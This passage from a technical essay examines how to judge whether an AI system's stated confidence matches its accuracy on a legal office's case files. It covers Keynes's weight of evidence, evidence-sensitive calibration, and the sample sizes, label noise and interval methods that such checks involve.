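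*Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) reports that philosophers still have no generally accepted formula for weight. Peden defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight by how imprecise the probability is. Roughly, the second urn would get a wide range of probabilities for white and the first a narrow one. Peden also warns that lawyers use the similar phrase "weight of evidence" for the balance of evidence for or against guilt, which is closer to what Keynes called probability.

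### A coin before and after 1,000 tosses

Suppose someone picks up an unfamiliar coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. For them, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. After 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads, it is still 50%. Philosophers call this Popper's paradox of ideal evidence, because a lot of excellent evidence seems to have made no difference.

The earlier tosses affect how the person should react to further evidence. If the next ten tosses all come up heads, the probability of heads rises to 92% for a coin with no earlier tosses, but only to 50.5% for the coin with 1,000. Keynes made the general point that the more people know about something, the less each additional observation tends to change their opinion.

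The evidence also changes how much the person can gain by investigating further. Averaged over all possible biases, someone who knows a coin's bias and always bets on the more likely side wins 75% of the time, so tossing the unfamiliar coin many times before betting on it is worthwhile. The person would gain almost nothing from more tosses of the coin that has already landed heads 500 times in 1,000.

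Keynes wasn't sure that weight mattered much in practice, since he found it hard to think of a clear example where it should affect a decision alongside probability. The two coins seem to be such an example, because both have a 50% chance of heads but only one is worth studying further. He accepted that people who know little may do best to learn more before they act. But he saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop learning, and called it "a very confusing problem".

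### Documents that should lower confidence, and outcomes that no document settles

Suppose the office has 100 files that contain an application and a contract, and the system concludes that the claim is valid in all of them. It is right on 90, so 90% is a reasonable confidence. The other side then sends a letter in every case. In 20 cases, the other side alleges that the signature is forged, and the claim is valid in only 12 of them. In the other 80, it doesn't allege forgery, and the claim is valid in 78. Confidence should fall to 60% on the 20 files with a forgery allegation and rise to 97.5% on the rest, although all 100 files have become more complete.

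A rule that confidence must rise whenever evidence arrives would therefore be wrong for this office. Zhang and colleagues do require such a rise, but it is more reasonable in their setting. The hints in their games are meant to help, whereas people who send letters to the office have no obligation to be helpful. The researchers also kept only the dialogues in which the guessing model eventually reached the correct answer.

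Evidence can also mislead. If an expert's report contains a mistake that nobody could detect from the file, a system that trusts the report may abandon a correct conclusion for a wrong one. The system is now less likely to be right about that case, but nothing in the file justifies lower confidence. On Keynes's view, the probability can be correct given the evidence even though the conclusion is false.

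Even a complete file can leave the answer to a question uncertain. Suppose the office also has to predict whether debtors will repay within a year, and 70% of debtors with a certain kind of file do. If the file holds everything anyone could know today, the right confidence in repayment is 70%, and the office has no document to wait for. A reviewer might wrongly take that 70% as a sign that something is missing, because the same figure could result from a missing document, such as an expert's report.

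### The definition of evidence-state calibration

Li and colleagues combine calibration with a condition on how confidence changes. For an evidence state $x$, let $c(x)$ be the system's confidence and $p^*(x)$ its probability of answering correctly. Their first criterion is ordinary calibration, applied to all the evidence states under study. The second criterion, evidence sensitivity, compares two states $s$ and $t$ of the same case $i$:

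$$c(x_{i,t})-c(x_{i,s})\approx p^*(x_{i,t})-p^*(x_{i,s}).$$

If the expert's report raises the system's chance of success from 50% to 90%, the system's confidence must rise by about 40 points. If the report does not change that chance, confidence should not change either, however long the report is. If a document lowers the chance of success, confidence must fall with it. Under this criterion, confidence depends on whether the evidence is sufficient, and the amount and completeness of the evidence matter only where they affect sufficiency.

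Li and colleagues then show that the total error has two parts. Let $\delta_{st}$ be the change in confidence from state $s$ to state $t$ minus the change in success probability. Let $D_i$ be the average of the squared $\delta_{st}$ over all ordered pairs of states in case $i$, including each state paired with itself. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-p^*)^2\right]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[(\bar c_i-\bar p_i^*)^2\right]}_{\text{between cases}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i[D_i]}_{\text{within cases}}.$$

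The bars denote averages over the states of one case, and a case with more states counts for more in $\mathbb{E}_i$. The between-case part shows whether the system's average confidence in each case matches its average success there. The within-case part shows whether confidence changes by the right amount when the evidence for that case changes.

The proof starts with one case, where the evaluator subtracts the success probability from the confidence in each state to get that state's error. The average squared error equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors. The squared mean error is the between-case part. The variance of any list of numbers is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs, including each number paired with itself. The difference between the errors in two states is $\delta_{st}$, so the variance is the within-case part.

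### A calibrated system that always says 70%

Suppose the office has two versions of every case, one with the complete file and one without the expert's report. The system has a 90% chance of being right on the complete version and 50% on the other, and it always states 70%. Like the earlier system that stated 85% on every file, it is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence. That confidence is 20 points too low on every complete file and 20 points too high on every incomplete one, so its squared error against the true success rates is 0.2² = 0.04.

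All of this error lies within cases, because the average confidence and the average success rate are both 70% in each case. When the report arrives, confidence doesn't change, but the chance of success changes by 40 points. Each case has four ordered pairs of states. The two that pair a state with itself contribute nothing, and the other two contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each. The average over all four pairs is 0.08, and the within-case part is half of that, 0.04.

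The table compares other systems that have the same success rates but state different confidences.

| Stated on complete files | Stated on incomplete files | Between-case error | Within-case error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the system's constant confidence from 70% to 80% leaves the within-case error at 0.04. Li and colleagues point out that this holds for any constant, so a system that ignores the evidence cannot reduce this part of its error.

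The system that states 80% and 60% moves its confidence in the right direction but only half as far as it should, so it is no longer calibrated. Its conclusions marked 80% are right 90% of the time, and those marked 60% are right 50% of the time. Its expected calibration error is 0.10, and the always-70% system's is zero. An office that chose by calibration error alone would pick the always-70% system, even though its stated confidence is further from the actual rate on every file.

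A system can meet both criteria, calibration and evidence sensitivity, and still state inaccurate figures. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success on a hard case with the report and 40% without it, and 100% and 60% on an easy case. For both cases, it states 90% with the report and 50% without it. Its confidence changes by the correct 40 points each time. It is also calibrated, because its average chance of success across the two cases is 90% when it states 90% and 50% when it states 50%. Yet all four figures are wrong by ten points. Calibration is measured across cases, so errors on easy cases can cancel errors on hard ones. Evidence sensitivity is measured within each case, so it misses errors that are the same with and without the report. Li and colleagues therefore aim to reduce the total squared error, which reaches zero only if every figure is right.

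An office that records single outcomes cannot see this error directly. The always-70% system has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A system that stated 90% and 50% would score 0.17, the lowest expected score possible at these success rates, because whether each conclusion is right would still be unpredictable. Li and colleagues show that comparing confidence with the success rate over several answers from the same evidence state reduces this unpredictable part of the score. With ten answers, the unpredictable part falls from 0.17 to 0.017, while the always-70% system's own error stays at 0.04 and becomes much easier to see.

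But repeated answers capture only the randomness in the system. The debtor in the earlier example either repaid or didn't. If the system predicts repayment in all ten runs, its measured success rate is 100% or 0%, and a sensible confidence of 70% looks wrong either way. To test that 70%, an evaluator has to average results over many debtors with similar files.

The choice of cases can distort the second criterion in a similar way. In the 20 cases with an alleged forgery, a system that concludes "valid" both before and after the letter is right on the same 12 files each time. Its success rate stays at 60%, while its confidence properly falls from 90% to 60%. An evaluator who studied only these cases would count that fall as an error. Over all 100 cases, average confidence and the success rate are both 90% before and after the letters. A fair test must therefore include every case in which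 a letter arrived, whatever the letter contained.

### One number or two

A system could report only its chance of being right, or it could also report how complete the evidence is. The case for reporting only the chance applies when a reviewer must accept or reject a conclusion now. If 70% is the true chance that the conclusion is right, and it already accounts for what is missing from the file, it determines the expected loss from a mistake. A reviewer who saw "70% likely, file half complete" might lower the 70% again for the missing half.

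The decision is different if the reviewer can wait. Suppose a wrong conclusion costs the office $1,000 and waiting for an expert's report costs $100. On a file without the report, the system has a 70% chance of being right now and a 90% chance with the report. Deciding now has an expected cost of $300, while waiting has an expected cost of $200, $100 for the delay and $100 for the remaining risk. On the debtor's complete file, the chance is also 70%, but waiting doesn't improve it, so deciding now costs $300 and waiting costs $400. Waiting therefore costs less on the first file and deciding now costs less on the second, even though the system's confidence is the same on both.

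Li and colleagues' method runs into this problem. It derives confidence from the probability that a model chooses to answer rather than seek more information. On the question about Alaska, the trained model had a confidence of 19% with all three paragraphs, close to its success rate of 20%. A rule that sends low-confidence cases back for more information would send this one back too, although there were no more supporting paragraphs to find.

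A percentage for completeness would solve only part of the problem, because the missing quarter of a file might be worthless or might decide the case. The reviewer needs an estimate of how much the missing document would improve the chance of a correct conclusion. That estimate is harder to get than either of the other figures because it concerns evidence the system hasn't seen.

American intelligence agencies have long reported how likely something is separately from how strong the basis for that judgment is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). An analyst may also state a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", which can reflect the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and the analyst's understanding of the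 topic. "Confidence" here describes the basis for a judgment, so it is closer to Keynes's weight than to the 85% that a language model states. To avoid confusion, the rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A National Intelligence University paper (NIU, 2024), with information up to April 2019, describes confusion and disagreement that continued through years of revised guidance. Agencies used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and most reports appeared to default to "moderate". Senior readers had trouble understanding the levels. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the system.

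NIU attributes part of the trouble to the same factors affecting judgments of both probability and confidence. In one of its two invented forecasts, an analyst says with moderate confidence that a country will "probably" invade its neighbour, which is plausible. In the other, the analyst says with low confidence that the country will "almost certainly" invade, which NIU calls nonsensical. Evidence poor enough to warrant low confidence can hardly justify near-certainty.

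This objection is weaker for case files. If 97% of claims of a certain type have turned out to be valid over many years, the system can reasonably be 97% sure that the next one is valid after reading only the application. The percentage has a solid basis in past cases even though the file is mostly empty. A general "confidence level" is therefore a poor second number, because a reader would not know whether it refers to the missing documents or to how well founded the 97% is.

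The office can avoid much of this by having the system name what is missing. For example, the system could write, "This conclusion has an 85% chance of being right. The expert's report is not in the file." The second statement needs no scale, and a clerk or a simple program can check it against a list of expected documents on the day the system writes it. It protects the reviewer even if the system's percentage doesn't depend on the evidence, as with the system that always states 70%. However, it doesn't show how much the report would matter, and a list of expected documents cannot reveal a gap that nobody anticipated.

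The percentage still has to be right on files with the report and on files without it. To check both, the office would have to split its forty settled cases a month into two smaller groups.

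## Why calibration estimates need many cases

When the office's reviewers settle a case, they learn whether the system's conclusion was right, but not whether it had an 85% chance of being right. An evaluator has to estimate that chance from the share of right conclusions among many cases with the same stated confidence, and luck alone can change that share substantially.

### The error in a single group of files

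Suppose the system really is right on 85% of the conclusions it marks 85%, and the files have nothing to do with one another. Among $n$ such files, the share of right conclusions typically differs from the true rate $p$ by one standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85%, the standard error is 11 percentage points for ten files, 5.6 for forty, 3.6 for 100 and 1.1 for 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of files, so halving it takes four times as many files.

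The office might get about ten files a month with conclusions stated at 85% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, all ten conclusions would be right in about 20% of months, and seven or fewer would be right in 18%.

The same calculation shows how strong the evidence is in the office's table of 100 files. Of the 40 conclusions the system marked 80%, it got 28 right, or 70%. A system with a true rate of 80% would do that badly or worse 9% of the time, so this result is compatible with perfect calibration. At 95% the shortfall is also ten points, but the evidence is much stronger. A calibrated system would average two errors in 40 files and would make six or more, as this one did, in only 1.4% of samples. At 60%, the system got 11 of 20 right where a calibrated one would average 12, which is no evidence either way.

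### Calibration error in a perfectly calibrated system

Chance alone makes the expected calibration error (ECE) positive in almost every sample, even if the true calibration error is exactly zero. A calibrated system will be a little above the diagonal in some bins and a little below it in others, and because the ECE ignores direction, these deviations add up instead of cancelling.

The size of this bias follows from the standard error. If the noise in a bin has roughly the shape of a bell curve, its average distance from zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard error. Suppose there are $K$ bins with $n/K$ files in each and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the same success rate $p$ in every bin. Then the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated system is

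$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{K\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With ten bins and a success rate of 80%, this gives the following values.

| Files | Files per bin | Average ECE under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

An ECE of 0.10 with 100 files and ten bins is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated system would produce it too. At forty settled cases a month, the office would need 25 months to collect the number of cases in the third row and almost 21 years to collect the number in the last.

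The office's system states only three values, which makes its ECE less noisy. If it were perfectly calibrated, 100 files with the same mix of confidences would give an ECE of about 0.05 on average. The observed ECE is 0.09, and a calibrated system would reach that or more in about 6% of samples, so the ECE alone falls just short of the usual 5% standard for evidence of miscalibration. The average gap is more informative here because it keeps its sign. The system reached nine fewer right conclusions than the 82 its stated confidences implied, a shortfall of 2.5 standard errors.

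The calibration term of the Brier score squares the distances, so it has the same problem. For these 100 files it was 0.0085, but a calibrated system would average 0.0045, so up to half of the apparent miscalibration could be noise. The Brier score as a whole doesn't have this bias because it is a plain average over files.

Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation. A million times, they generated outcomes for an imaginary classifier that was perfectly calibrated by construction, with confidences distributed like those of a real image classifier, and calculated the error with fifteen equal-width bins. They used a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, but found the same kind of effect. The estimated error was systematically large, even though the true error was zero.

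They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, because taking the absolute value of a gap adds error on average only when noise changes the gap's sign. If a system is 20 points overconfident in some bin, one sample may show a gap of 15 points and the next a gap of 25, which average to the true gap. If the true gap is zero, deviations in either direction count as error and can't cancel. Small samples therefore understate the difference between good and bad systems, because they raise the measured error of good systems and barely change that of bad ones.

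This can lead to wrong decisions. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used different calibration measures to choose among three methods of recalculating the confidences. Using the usual ECE led to the best method for three of the classifiers, and using a less biased measure led to it for seven. They identified the best method by fitting smooth curves to the data, so the benchmark was itself an estimate, but the difference is large.

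Using fewer bins reduces the noise but allows more cancellation within bins, which made the rival system's measured error vanish when all its files fell into one bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in 2019 that with unlimited data any binned calibration error underestimates the true one, according to Roelofs and colleagues. With limited data, noise also biases the estimate upward, and either bias can be larger. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the number of bins that minimized the bias grew with the sample size.

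The effect of extra bins is easiest to see in the squared version of the error, where noise adds about $Kp(1-p)/n$. An evaluator who doubles the number of bins therefore needs twice as many files to keep the false error the same. Subtracting the expected noise helps because it leaves only the random fluctuation, which grows with $\sqrt{K}$.

### What happens when researchers shrink a benchmark

Several research groups have tested this on real language models by remeasuring calibration on random subsets of a large question set. All the experiments below that report figures used token probabilities, but the statistics are the same for stated confidence.

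Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, studied whether models are calibrated when they choose between "he" and "she" in sentences about people's occupations. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators judged the stereotype to favour. For one model, DeepSeek-8B, they drew random subsets of five different sizes from a set of 771 sentences, with 100 subsets of each size.

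| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean expected calibration error (ECE) falls as the subsets grow, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.023. The fall is small because DeepSeek-8B has a large true error, so the gaps between its confidence and accuracy in each bin rarely change sign, and noise adds little to the estimate. By contrast, a perfectly calibrated system with 80% accuracy, measured on 50 cases with ten bins, would show an ECE of about 0.14 from sampling noise alone.

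The last standard deviation is too small for anyone who collects new cases. A subset of 500 contains 65% of the sentences, so any two subsets share most of their sentences and have to give similar results. The usual statistical correction for sampling from a small pool raises 0.008 to about 0.013. The value for 50 sentences implies about the same figure, since ten times as many cases should cut the spread by a factor of about three. The top row applies to an office with 50 cases, and two standard deviations there are almost eight points in either direction.

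Evaluators may need to know only which of two systems is better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many questions with known answers this takes. They compared three "base" language models, trained only to continue text, with their "instruct" versions, trained further to follow instructions. The base version had the lower ECE in all three pairs. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 subsets of questions, and they looked for the smallest size at which the base version had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of subsets.

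Small differences in calibration take many more questions to detect than large ones. In eight of nine comparisons, between 48 and 197 questions were enough to tell two versions of a model apart. Llama 3.1 needed the fewest on MMLU, a general exam, where the two versions had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.009 and 0.261, a difference of about 25 percentage points. The ninth comparison, Ministral 3 on a test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA, took 750 questions. Its ECEs were 0.135 and 0.169, a difference of about three points.

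Kong and colleagues describe 750 questions as 7.7% of a calibration set of 9,741. However, they drew the 750 from a different set of 1,221, so each subset held 61% of the available questions and the results varied less than they would on new questions. They found that 500 questions were too few and 750 were enough, but tried no sizes in between. Correcting both sizes for the small pool puts the number of new questions needed somewhere between 850 and 1,900. The office would need 21 months of settled cases to reach even the lower figure.

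Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, give a much higher figure of about 6,000 questions. They evaluated 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, they also drew 50 subsets of each size from 10% to 90% of the set, with equal numbers of questions from every subject. They concluded that the ECE settles near its value on the full set once a subset holds at least half the questions.

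An evaluator can detect a large calibration error with far fewer than 6,000 cases. Tao and colleagues judged how many cases were enough by how closely subsets agreed with the full set, and a subset of half the questions agrees partly because it overlaps with the full set. GPT-4.1 mini answered 76% of the questions correctly, so the share right in a random tenth of them, about 1,200 questions, has a standard error of only 1.2 points. This is accurate enough to detect the model's ECE of 0.168 for stated percentages, but not to rank models with nearly equal ECEs, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.119) and DeepSeek's chat model (0.112). Even with all 12,032 questions, the share each of these two models gets right has a standard error of 0.4 points.

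The number of cases an evaluator needs therefore depends on the size of the difference they want to find. An evaluator can detect that a system is 25 percentage points overconfident with tens of cases, but needs thousands to confirm that it is within two or three points of perfect calibration.

### Why high confidence takes the most cases

Reviewers are most likely to skip their own check when the system states a high confidence, so errors there matter most. Suppose the system states confidence $c$ but its true success rate is $p$. An evaluator wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated system only 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. Approximating the binomial distribution by a bell curve, the number of files needed at that one level is

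$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{c(1-c)}+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{c-p}\right)^2.$$

In every row of the next table, the system is wrong twice as often as it implies.

| Stated confidence | True success rate | Files needed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 99% | 98% | 790 |

The evaluator is in effect counting errors. Among 150 files marked 95%, a calibrated system would make seven or eight errors, and a system that is right 90% of the time would make 15. Among 790 files marked 99%, a calibrated system would make about 8, and a system that is right 98% of the time would make about 16. The test needs roughly the same number of errors in both cases, but a more reliable system makes them less often, so the evaluator needs more files. A short run without errors proves little, since a system that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting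 20 files in a row right.

The comparison changes if the gap stays the same size. Detecting a true rate of 75% behind a stated 80% takes about 420 files, more than detecting 90% behind a stated 95%, because results vary more in the middle of the scale. Whether high confidence takes the most files to check therefore depends on how large a gap the evaluator will tolerate at each level. Many offices could live with a five-point gap at 80%, which means 25 errors per 100 files instead of 20. The same gap at 95% doubles the errors from five to ten, in files that nobody checks.

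In the office's table, 40% of the files, or 16 a month, have a stated confidence of 95%. Collecting 150 such files would take more than nine months, and the evaluator would learn about only that one level of confidence.

### Splitting the cases by evidence

To find out whether confidence follows the evidence, the office has to look at complete and incomplete files separately. The system that states 85% on every file is right on 95% of the complete ones and 75% of the incomplete ones. By the same formula, the office needs about 91 incomplete files to show that the system's accuracy on them is below 85%. Collecting that many takes four and a half months if half of all files lack the expert's report, and almost two years if one in ten does.

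Each further distinction increases the number of files needed. Collecting 91 files for each of the sixteen evidence states would require 1,456 files, or three years of cases. Rare combinations would take longer, and a system may well handle them worst.

Measuring a difference also takes more cases than measuring a single rate. Suppose the system is right about 80% of the time and the office wants to estimate its success rate to within five points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 246 files. To estimate equally precisely how much the success rate changes when the report is present, the office has to split the files into half with the report and half without. Each half gives a less certain rate, and the difference combines the uncertainties of both. The standard error is therefore twice as large for the same number of files, so the office needs four times as many, or about 983.

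An evaluator might instead group files by both confidence and completeness when calculating ECE. The office's three groups would become six, and the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated system on 100 files would rise from 0.05 to 0.07. Splitting the groups would make the system look worse even if the report made no difference.

### When 100 files are worth fewer than 100

All these numbers assume that each file brings new and correct information about the same system. Real files often don't.

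Some cases are related. If four claims arise from one building project and depend on the same clause, a system that misreads the clause will probably get all four wrong. When files come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the office's 40 files a month come in groups of four, and the correlation between the system's results within a group is 0.5, they provide as much information as 16 independent files. If the system always gets all four files in a group right or all four wrong, they provide only as much as 10.

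Running a system several times on the same question also creates related cases. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) asked a small Llama model 47 trick questions, three times under each of four instructions that called for different amounts of reasoning. Each instruction produced 141 answers, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.7, these give about as much information as 59 independent answers. Hiremath and Hiremath warn that standard studies use hundreds to thousands of samples and that their own calibration errors are "indicative rather than precise".

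Another reason not to rely on those errors is that the reported average gaps run from 0.25 to 0.49, while every reported ECE is below 0.11. The ECE can't be smaller than the size of the average gap on the same answers, because it adds up the same distances without any cancelling out. Comparing the two is a useful check on any calibration study and needs no extra data.

Hiremath and Hiremath also lost most of their answers, because only 574 of 1,368 responses, including some from a larger model, contained both an answer and a confidence that they could score. They point out that a model may be more likely to hedge or leave out the number when it is unsure, which would make it look more confident than it is in the remaining answers. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 for the smallest model. An evaluator who starts with forty files and loses seven this way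 has less data and possibly a biased sample.

Wrong labels cause a different kind of damage. Suppose the reviewers' rulings are wrong at a rate $e$, regardless of whether the system was right. A true success rate $p$ then appears as

$$p-e(2p-1).$$

If 3.5% of rulings are wrong, a system that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 91.9% of the time. An evaluator would call it overconfident by three points, and more cases would only make the evaluator more certain of the mistake. At 60%, the same rate of wrong rulings lowers apparent accuracy by less than one point. Wrong rulings therefore look very much like overconfidence when stated confidence is high.

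Wrong labels also increase the number of cases needed to detect a difference between two success rates. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured difference shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size, so detecting it takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many cases. That is 16% more cases when 3.5% of labels are wrong and 56% more when 10% are wrong.

Khan and Misri (2026) give an example of such a rate in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They tested a small classifier that sorts messages into categories on 1,065 items with answers written by a language model. A second, independent language model disagreed with 3.5% of those answers. The classifier's choice counted as wrong on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the rest.

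Some of these items may have wrong labels, and others may be hard or ambiguous, since the second labeller can also be mistaken. Either way, the disputed items add about one point more to the measured error rate than the same number of ordinary items would have. The classifier fails more often on them, so it is too simple to assume that label errors are independent of the system's result. If reviewers disagree about the same difficult files on which the system fails, the formula above gives only a rough estimate of the effect of wrong labels.

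Finally, the system may change. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the office collects only 120 settled cases per version. At the table's proportions, 48 of them would carry a confidence of 95%, less than a third of the 150 needed to tell 95% from 90%. The office can't simply pool the versions, because that assumes the update left the calibration unchanged, and checking this assumption also takes many cases. To detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% between two versions, with the same error rates as before, the office would need about 710 cases from each, which would take almost 18 months per version. Changing the office's instructions to the system raises the same problem.

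### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical statisticians face similar limits when they test a model that predicts disease, because each patient also gives one outcome. Van Calster and colleagues, who described the four levels of calibration, mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for drawing a calibration curve. The rarer outcome therefore determines how many cases are needed, and for the office that outcome is a wrong conclusion. The more accurate the system is, the longer the office must wait to collect 200 wrong conclusions. At 73% accuracy, this takes about 740 files, or a year and a half. At 90%, it takes 2,000 files, or more than four years.

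*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* calculates the sample size from the precision an evaluator wants for a particular measure, rather than setting a fixed minimum. The office can do the same for the slope of the logistic recalibration. The slope of 0.60 from its 100 files has a standard error of 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 1.08 and includes the ideal value of 1. The office would need about 580 files to estimate the slope to within 0.2 in either direction, and about 2,300, or almost five years of settled cases, to estimate it to within 0.1.

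These numbers depend heavily on how widely the system's stated confidences vary. The office's system uses values from 60% to 95%, and this wide range makes the regression slope easier to estimate. If the system were perfectly calibrated but stated only 80% and 85%, each on half the files, the office would need about 22,000 files to estimate the slope to within 0.2.

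## What can be measured with tens or hundreds of cases

An office with forty settled files a month can't draw a precise reliability diagram, but it can answer narrower questions by estimating fewer quantities, each from more of the files. It can also collect a different kind of data by rerunning the system on files it already has or by writing test cases whose true probabilities it knows.

### One number instead of a curve

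The average gap uses every file to estimate a single number. In the office's table of 100 files, the gap was nine points, which is 2.5 times the standard error for a calibrated system. A calibrated system would show a gap that large in about 1% of samples. The groups marked 60% and 80% gave little evidence of a fault when examined separately. But all three groups fell short of their stated confidence, so their shortfalls add up in the average gap while much of the noise cancels.

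The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The gap's standard error, calculated from the observed shares, is 4.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 17.4 points. The office can say that the system is overconfident, but not whether the overconfidence is trivial or serious.

With the same error rates as before (5% false alarms, 80% detection), the office needs about 110 files to detect an average gap of nine points, 40 to detect 15 points and 25 to detect 20. One month of files is therefore enough to detect large overconfidence.

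Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average gap, as the rival system's did. The office can look for one such pattern by calculating the gap separately for complete and incomplete files. With fifty files of each kind, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of almost nine points, so only a difference of about 17 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Comparing the same files before and after removing documents is more precise.

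### Recalibrating with two numbers

The slope of the logistic recalibration, 0.60 with a standard error of 0.25, is too uncertain to use as it stands. Shrinkage makes such an estimate more stable by pulling it towards a value that was plausible before the data came in, here the value for a calibrated system. It helps to write the curve so that zero means "no correction":

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}=x+\alpha+\beta\,(x-\ln 4),\qquad x=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

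Since ln 4 is the log odds of 80%, $\alpha$ is the correction at a stated confidence of 80%, and $\beta$ is the slope minus 1. The evaluator chooses the values that maximise

$$\ell(\alpha,\beta)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2\tau_\alpha^2}-\frac{\beta^2}{2\tau_\beta^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the log likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the outcomes. The other two terms penalise large corrections. The evaluator sets $\tau_\alpha$ and $\tau_\beta$ in advance to express how large a correction would be unsurprising. With $\tau_\alpha=0.5$, a stated 80% could easily mean anything from 60% to 92%. With $\tau_\beta=0.25$, the slope could easily lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

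For the office's files, shrinkage with these settings raises the slope from 0.60 to 0.80. Stated confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% become 53%, 71% and 90%, compared with 56%, 69% and 85% without shrinkage. The largest change is at 95%, where the unshrunk curve closely fitted six wrong conclusions. The evaluator's prior assumption matters most when data are scarce. Shrinkage would move an unshrunk slope of 0.60 to about 0.88 with forty files, but only to about 0.64 with 1,000.

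If the system is badly overconfident, shrinkage makes it look better than it is, and the office won't see this until it has more files. An evaluator should therefore report the result with and without shrinkage. After a model update, the office can shrink towards the previous version's curve instead of towards perfect calibration, which is a compromise between pooling data from the two versions and starting again.

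### Fewer levels and honest intervals

The office can instruct the system to state only a few confidence values. If it had combined 60% and 80% into one level, the 60 files at that level would have had 39 right conclusions, or 65%, with a standard error of 6 points. The original groups of 20 and 40 had standard errors of 11 and 7 points. But resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well the levels separate files with right conclusions from files with wrong ones, would have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.0126 to 0.0096.

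Each remaining level then needs an interval. The textbook interval, called the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small groups and for rates near 0 or 100%. If the system is right on 20 files out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, note that Wald intervals can also extend beyond 0 or 100%, and that Wilson intervals usually contain the true rate about as often as they claim to. For $n$ files with a share $\hat p$ right, the 95% Wilson interval is

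$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 20 right out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and runs from 83% to 100%. Over repeated samples, 95% exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually a little wider than Wilson intervals.

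Evaluators can also estimate the range of results a calibrated system would produce. In 2007 the meteorological researchers Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed drawing this range on the reliability diagram as "consistency bars". A computer simulates whether each answer is right, using its stated confidence as the probability, and repeats this many times. The bar at each confidence level shows the range that contained the share of right answers in 95% of the repetitions. A point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration.

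| Stated confidence | Right | 95% Wilson interval for the true rate | Range for a calibrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34% to 74% | 40% to 80% |
| 80% | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% | 67.5% to 92.5% |
| 95% | 34 of 40 (85%) | 71% to 93% | 87.5% to 100% |

Only the 95% group falls outside its range. But checking three groups gives three chances of a false alarm. A calibrated system would have a 1.4% chance of making six or more errors in the 95% group. Multiplying that by three, a standard cautious correction, gives 4.2%, just below the usual 5% threshold.

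To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the conclusions at some level are right, the office needs 59 files in a row without an error. To claim with the same confidence that at least 99% are right, it needs 299.

### Why the bootstrap fails for calibration error

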